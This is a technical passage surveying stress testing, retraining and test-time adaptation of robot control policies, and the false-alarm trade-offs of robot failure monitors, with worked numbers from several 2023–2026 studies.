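A condition with a 50% success rate scores 0.25, and one with a 95% rate scores about 0.05. The score is low for both easy and impossible conditions, without requiring an estimate of the best possible reward. But a condition in which the policy always fails scores zero even if success is possible, and these failures are the most important ones to find in a stress test. A curriculum based on this score reaches such conditions only if practice on easier ones first raises the success rate above zero.

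Adapting the conditions also has a drawback. The situations a policy meets during training already shift as the policy changes, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the curriculum adds another distribution shift. The policy's estimates of future reward therefore have to adjust to both shifts.

### Using test results as starting points

*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin et al., 2025) puts a testing tool inside the training process. The tool compares the policy's results from two starting states, where one is an easier version of the other, for example with an obstacle removed. Anything that works in the harder state also works in the easier one. If the policy gets less reward in the easier state in every repeated run, the tool records that state as a bug. This largely solves the problem of telling whether a failure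 was avoidable, since the policy's own result in the harder state is evidence that it could have done better.

The test runs after every 2% of training. Between tests, each new rollout starts from a recorded bug with probability

$$p^*=\alpha(1-\Delta)$$

and otherwise from an ordinary state. Here $\Delta$ is the average change in reward from one rollout to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. If successive rewards differ by 10%, 45% of rollouts start from bugs. If they differ by 50%, only 25% do, which gives an unstable policy more ordinary practice.

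Retraining clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of six simple games and driving tasks, and slightly reduced it in two others. The results were mixed in the remaining two, including the two-legged walker. Eniser and colleagues suspect that on harder tasks, training on bugs made the policy lose its ability to handle ordinary starts. They also warn that a policy can overfit when there are only a few bugs, and lowered $\alpha$ to 0.35 on one task for this reason.

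### One agent that challenges and another that revises

RALLY, a system from November 2026, applies the same idea to control programs instead of neural networks. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, start with a program that a language model has written to control a robot arm. The program calls tools that find objects in camera images and move the gripper. An agent called Alice looks for weaknesses, and another called Bob revises the program. They repeat these steps in simulation:

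1. The current program runs in the original scenes and in all of Alice's earlier ones.
2. Alice reads the program and the records of these runs, and builds new scenes to exploit a suspected weakness. If the program locates objects only at the start, for example, Alice can move one during the run.
3. Alice tries the program in the new scenes and picks one where it fails.
4. Bob revises the program.
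5. The revision replaces the old program only if it succeeds more often in the new scene and no less often in any earlier one.

Alice's score depends on whether Bob can fix the problem:

$$U=(1-s_0)\max(0,\ s_{\text{end}}-s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the success rate in a scene before the revision and $s_{\text{end}}$ is the rate two rounds later. A scene that goes from 0% to 80% earns 0.8 points, and one that goes from 50% to 100% earns 0.25. An impossible scene earns nothing. The scores go into Alice's prompt to guide later choices, and Alice has to stop using a type of change after two scenes of that type earn almost nothing.

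Yoo and colleagues tested the finished programs on altered versions of LIBERO tasks that Alice had not seen. Across four systems for writing robot programs, average success rose by 14 to 20 percentage points. On 12 of the tasks, they also compared other ways of choosing the practice scenes:

| Source of practice scenes | Change in average success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random scenes | −0.3 |
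| Random scenes that the program solves about half the time | −1.3 |
| Scenes that a language model develops from past success rates | −0.4 |
| Alice, without access to the program | +2.5 |
| Alice, with access to the program | +14.8 |

Revising on random scenes did not help, so extra rounds of revision can't explain the improvement. Most of the gain came from reading the program, and no agent can read a neural network's weights in the same way. The 2.5-point gain without access to the program is therefore the better guide to what such a system could achieve with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

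The improvement carried over to a real Franka arm that had to put a can in a box. In the ordinary scene, success rose from 8 of 20 trials to all 20. The original program failed every time when something hid the can from the main camera or when the box moved during the run. The revised program succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with the can hidden and in all 20 with the box moving. Alice still needs written guidelines on what to vary and can build only scenes that the simulator supports. Bob can't repair the tools that the program calls, and if one of them gives the wrong position for an object, Alice may look for the fault in the wrong part of the program.

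## Adapting a policy while it is running

Retraining happens before the robot is deployed, so, like domain randomization, it covers only conditions that somebody thought to include. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* that if something else changes after deployment, another round of retraining interrupts the robot's work.

A policy can also fail under a condition its designers foresaw, if that condition calls for different behavior and the policy can't recognize it. Suppose half of a company's robot arms have worn motors that carry out only half of every commanded movement. The camera images look the same on both kinds of arm. If the policy multiplies all its commands by one fixed number, 1.2 gives the smallest average squared error. The healthy arms then move 20% too far, and the worn ones stop 40% short. No fixed number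 suits both, so the policy has to identify which kind of arm it is controlling while it runs.

### What a stress test contributes

Engineers can use stress-test results to decide which changes to prepare for. If a search finds falls when a walking robot carries a load on one leg but none when a motor is weak, they should prepare for loads first. They can also use the recorded failures to train a failure monitor, a program that raises an alarm during a rollout when the policy looks likely to fail.

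The conditions under which a policy fails also make a good test set for the adaptation method. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) pairs a method for adapting during use with RoboStress, a suite of simulated execution errors. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests fourteen policies by changing the scene in the middle of a rollout and comparing the result with a rollout that has the same start, random seed and earlier movements but no change. A simple program that cleans up the camera images recovered part of the success lost to sensor noise.

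A test set for adaptation needs ordinary conditions as well as disturbances, because a method that keeps adjusting a healthy robot can make it perform worse. Some tests should remove the disturbance partway through to check that the robot returns to normal. Testers have to run the policy and the adaptation method together in every test, because results for the frozen policy no longer describe what the robot will do.

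Two recent methods, RoboAda and TEMPO, adapt the policy using only what the robot measures while it works, not failures found by a stress test.

### RoboAda: inferring a change from the robot's own motion

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, consider changes that a camera can't see, such as a worn joint or an object much heavier than it looks. They argue that the policy's plan is usually still right in these cases, but the robot no longer moves as commanded. Their method, published in November 2026, leaves the policy frozen and corrects the commands:

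1. The policy plans a short series of movements, and the robot carries them out.
2. A network trained on the normal robot takes the measured motion and calculates which commands would have produced it on that robot. If the arm moved half as far as it should have, these commands are half the size of the ones actually sent.
3. For each direction of movement, RoboAda compares three hypotheses: nothing has changed, the robot scales and shifts every command, or its response depends on the situation, as when it picks up a heavy object. Each hypothesis predicts the new data before RoboAda fits it to them, and better predictions earn it more weight.
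4. RoboAda chooses the next commands to give the smallest expected error under these weights.

If the hypotheses differ only in how they scale commands, and each scale is known exactly, the corrected command is

$$x=p\,\frac{\sum_m w_m a_m}{\sum_m w_m a_m^2}$$

where $p$ is the planned command, $a_m$ is the share of a command that the robot carries out under hypothesis $m$, and $w_m$ is the weight of that hypothesis. With equal weights on a healthy arm ($a=1$) and a worn one ($a=0.5$), RoboAda multiplies the command by 1.2, the same compromise as the fixed policy. When the worn arm has 90% of the weight, the multiplier is 1.7, and with certainty it is 2. In simulation, RoboAda's estimate of the scale reached the true value within four to six rounds.

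Weighting the hypotheses matters most when the disturbance is random noise that averages to zero. A method that always assumes the robot has changed will fit the noise and pass it on to the commands. Under this noise, using only the scale-and-shift hypothesis lowered success from 58.9% to 50.9%, while weighting all three hypotheses raised it to 62.8%. For lasting physical changes, one hypothesis worked about as well as three.

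The main comparison used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future camera images along with the robot's actions, on simulated LIBERO tasks. The table includes four of the seven rival methods:

| Method | Success under seven physical changes | Success when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| TTT layer | 30.2% | 47.5% |
| JEPA-TTT | 45.5% | 86.3% |
| ALRA | 46.8% | 95.0% |
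| GrBAL | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |

RoboAda beat the next-best method, GrBAL, by 17.3 points, but the last column is just as important. GrBAL gains 19.3 points when the robot has changed and loses 13.7 when it hasn't, so it lowers average performance unless at least 42% of rollouts involve a change. RoboAda had no such loss here. With π0.5, it lost 2.5 points on the unchanged robot and gained 25.8 on the changed one, so it improves average performance if more than about 9% of rollouts involve a change.

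Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild the competing methods because none was designed for a policy that plans several movements at once. The original developers might have got better results from them. A fairer test is the joint faults from RoboStress, which other researchers designed. On these, RoboAda raised Cosmos Policy's success rate from 38.3% to 75.3%, compared with 68.7% with GrBAL. In the hardest case, which combined doubled friction with an error in compensating for gravity, GrBAL did better, with 62.5% success against RoboAda's 55.0%.

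RoboAda learned to adapt from recordings of the normal robot and from made-up changes, including robots that carry out between 25% and 160% of each command. Several of the test conditions fall within these ranges, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it adapts to completely unfamiliar changes. An engineer could use stress-test results to choose the ranges.

The method can't help when the plan is wrong. It raised Cosmos Policy's success only from 2.5% to 10.0% in LIBERO-MAX cases where the target moved during the rollout and the robot also had a hidden physical change. It also can't command more motion than the controller allows, and Zhang and colleagues have tested it only in simulation.

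### TEMPO: updating a walking policy from its own value estimates

A walking robot with a weight on one leg may need a different gait, not just larger commands. TEMPO (Alfarra and colleagues, October 2026) therefore changes the policy itself. It uses the critic, a network that many reinforcement-learning algorithms train alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow an action. Engineers usually discard the critic after training, but TEMPO keeps it unchanged and shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimates, so it needs no new rewards.

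The robot stores observations as it walks. After every 128 time steps, TEMPO takes a batch of $B$ observations and makes one small change to the policy to increase

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[Q(o_i,a_i)+\lambda H(o_i,a_i)\right]$$

where $a_i$ is the policy's action for observation $o_i$, $Q$ is the critic's estimate, and $H$ measures how widely the critic spreads its prediction over possible values. The setting $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the experiments.

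The critic's estimates can be wrong because it learned them under the training conditions. Suppose it assigns a value of 10 to a short step and 12 to a long stride, which is correct for an unloaded robot. With three kilograms on one leg, the long stride may be worth only 5, but the update still favors it. These errors don't cancel out, because the update shifts the policy toward the actions with the highest estimates, which are more likely to be overestimates.

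The term $H$ rewards a wide spread, which is meant to keep the policy from settling on a few actions with confident but wrong estimates. In six simulated tests, adding the term raised the average reward by 0.5 to 1.6 points over maximizing $Q$ alone, even though a wide spread can also mean that the critic is unsure. TEMPO also prioritizes storing and training on observations with low estimated values, such as moments when the robot slips. This had a larger effect, adding 1.0 to 2.3 points.

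Alfarra and colleagues tested TEMPO on a simulated Unitree Go2 robot carrying a weight on its leg or torso over slippery or rocky ground. Across eight combinations, TEMPO raised the average reward from 11.2 to 14.1. The same policy averages 25.6 on flat ground without a weight, so TEMPO recovered about a fifth of the lost reward. The policy had been trained without domain randomization, which left a lot of room for improvement, but TEMPO also helped a policy trained with it. The robot's performance returned to normal when the simulated conditions did.

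TEMPO ran for four minutes on the onboard processor of a real Go2 robot with weights attached to two legs. The researchers then scored how closely the robot followed five speed commands, with five three-second trials per command and a maximum score of 150. The average score rose from 89.8 to 98.7, and scores improved for every command. This is good evidence of a modest gain in speed tracking, but such short trials provide little evidence about rare falls.

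TEMPO needs a critic that uses only measurements available on the robot. Many walking policies are trained with a critic that also receives exact information from the simulator, so these policies would need a new critic. Developers can check a critic on recorded stress-test failures before relying on it. If its estimates stay high until just before the robot falls, TEMPO is unlikely to correct the behavior that leads to the fall.

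### FAR: learning from a failed attempt

When a failure does no lasting damage, the robot can try again. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, July 2026) updates the policy between attempts. The policies were trained by imitation, and the failures come from the robot's current task rather than an earlier stress test.

After a failed attempt, the arm returns to its starting position and the objects stay where they are. A critic trained on demonstrations estimates how promising each moment of the attempt was, and FAR selects the 10% of movements after which this estimate fell the most. For each one, it generates 64 alternatives from the policy, discards those too close to the failed movement or too far from it, and keeps the eight that the critic rates highest. Ten training steps then make these alternatives more likely and the failed movement less likely. This takes a few seconds. FAR also adds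 small random changes to the robot's movements on the next attempt, so that the robot tries something new.

The table shows average success in simulation, with up to five attempts:

| Tasks | One attempt | Retrying without an update | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ManiSkill and RoboSuite tasks | 47.0% | 59.1% | 63.4% |
| Three RoboMimic tasks | 52.2% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

About 70% of the improvement comes from retrying alone. Even so, plain retries help much less than independent attempts would. On a task where the robot pokes a cube with a tool, the success rate was 36.0% with one attempt and 37.3% with five. Five independent attempts would have succeeded about 89% of the time, so the policy must be repeating its mistakes or leaving the cube somewhere it can't handle. FAR raised the success rate only to 39.3%.

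On a real arm, FAR raised average success by 11.7 percentage points over a single attempt, or about seven more successes in 60 trials (20 on each of three tasks). Part of the gain again comes from having up to three attempts.

FAR relies on the simulator or a human observer to report whether each attempt succeeded. Hao and colleagues also tried a version that used the critic to detect trouble during an attempt, but the robot kept going back to earlier positions instead of making progress. This version's average success rate was 56.2%, compared with 74.9% for standard FAR and 68.3% for plain retries.

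An earlier method, *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), gets more information from each failure by asking the user. It collects one demonstration of what the robot should have done. A program then looks for the smallest change to the scene that would make the policy act as demonstrated, such as replacing a glass mug with a ceramic one. If the user confirms that the material doesn't matter, the program makes copies of the demonstration with other materials and retrains the policy on them. A tester could use this method on failures from a stress test.

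### Training a failure monitor on discovered crashes

After comparing fuzzers, Kang and colleagues trained monitors for the two-legged walker on the crashes that each search method had found. Each dataset had 3,000 recordings of 25 time steps. Of these recordings, 30% came from just before a crash, and the rest were random stretches of successful rollouts.

The monitors also recognized crashes found by other search methods, usually with over 95% accuracy. Most false-alarm rates were below 1%, and the highest was 5.16%. But a monitor can have high overall accuracy and still miss many crashes. One trained on crashes from random testing was 93.2% accurate on CureFuzz's crashes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.24%. If 30% of the test recordings were crashes, it must have missed about 22% of them.

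The larger problem is that crashes are much rarer in use than in the training data. The walker crashes in 1.6% of ordinary rollouts, so 10,000 rollouts include 160 crashes and 9,840 successes. A monitor that detects 95% of crashes raises 152 correct alarms. The number of false ones depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 61% |
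| 5.2% | 512 | 23% |

If 30% of the rollouts crashed, as in the training data, about 98% of alarms at the 1% rate would be real. Quoting only results from such data will make the monitor look far more useful than it is.

Even 61% may be too optimistic, because Kang and colleagues measured false alarms on one 25-step stretch per successful rollout. A 300-step rollout contains 12 such stretches. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 11% of successful rollouts would trigger at least one, and only 12% of alarms would be real. Neighboring stretches are similar, so the true share of real alarms is probably between 12% and 61%.

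Adding detectors has a similar drawback. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which uses one detector for erratic movement and another for a robot that keeps acting without making progress. Two detectors can catch more kinds of failure, but if each has a 1% false-alarm rate, their combined rate may be as high as 2%.

A monitor can also miss failures unlike those it learned from. In a real-robot test in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor caught all six attempts that failed on the second of two cups and none of the four that failed on the first. Those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. Training examples should therefore come from every known failure mode, including early ones.

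### When an alarm is worth acting on

A correct alarm is useful only if the robot or its operator can still do something about the failure. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by saving the simulator's state throughout each rollout and trying different responses from the same saved state. For OpenVLA-OFT on altered LIBERO tasks, only 14 of 66 failed rollouts contained a moment from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also stop, back away and try again. In some other conditions, the same recovery movement made success less likely.

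Monitors can also score well with warnings that come too late. Successful rollouts end when the robot finishes the task, while failed ones often continue until the time limit, so elapsed time alone can separate them. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a result from *RESCUE* in which a simple counter distinguished failures from successes perfectly. Controlling for this effect lowered another monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance.

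If the response is to stop and start over, the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting is

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot d\cdot\frac{S}{C}$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts that fail, $d$ is the share of failures the monitor detects, $S$ is the cost saved by stopping a failing rollout, and $C$ is the cost of a false alarm, including the new attempt. Suppose stopping early saves 20 seconds, a false alarm wastes 60, and the monitor detects 95% of failures. The limit is 3.5% for a policy that fails in 10% of rollouts, but only 0.5% for one that fails in 1.6%. The better the policy, the fewer false alarms its monitor can afford.

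In the *RESCUE* experiments, even an ideal monitor that identified every failure immediately would save time only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. In 15 comparisons with real monitors, stopping on an alarm never saved time over leaving the robot alone. But *RESCUE* counted mainly the time spent on movements and resets. If an alarm prevents a fall that would take an hour to repair, $S$ is 3,600 seconds instead of 20. At a failure rate of 1.6%, the limit on false alarms then rises to about 93%, so almost any monitor that warns early enough is worth using.

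To measure the false-alarm rate, a tester can run the monitor on ordinary rollouts and record its alarms without acting on them. About 300 successful rollouts without a false alarm are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Published tests on real robots are often much smaller. In another task from *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful rollouts. With so few rollouts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 47%.
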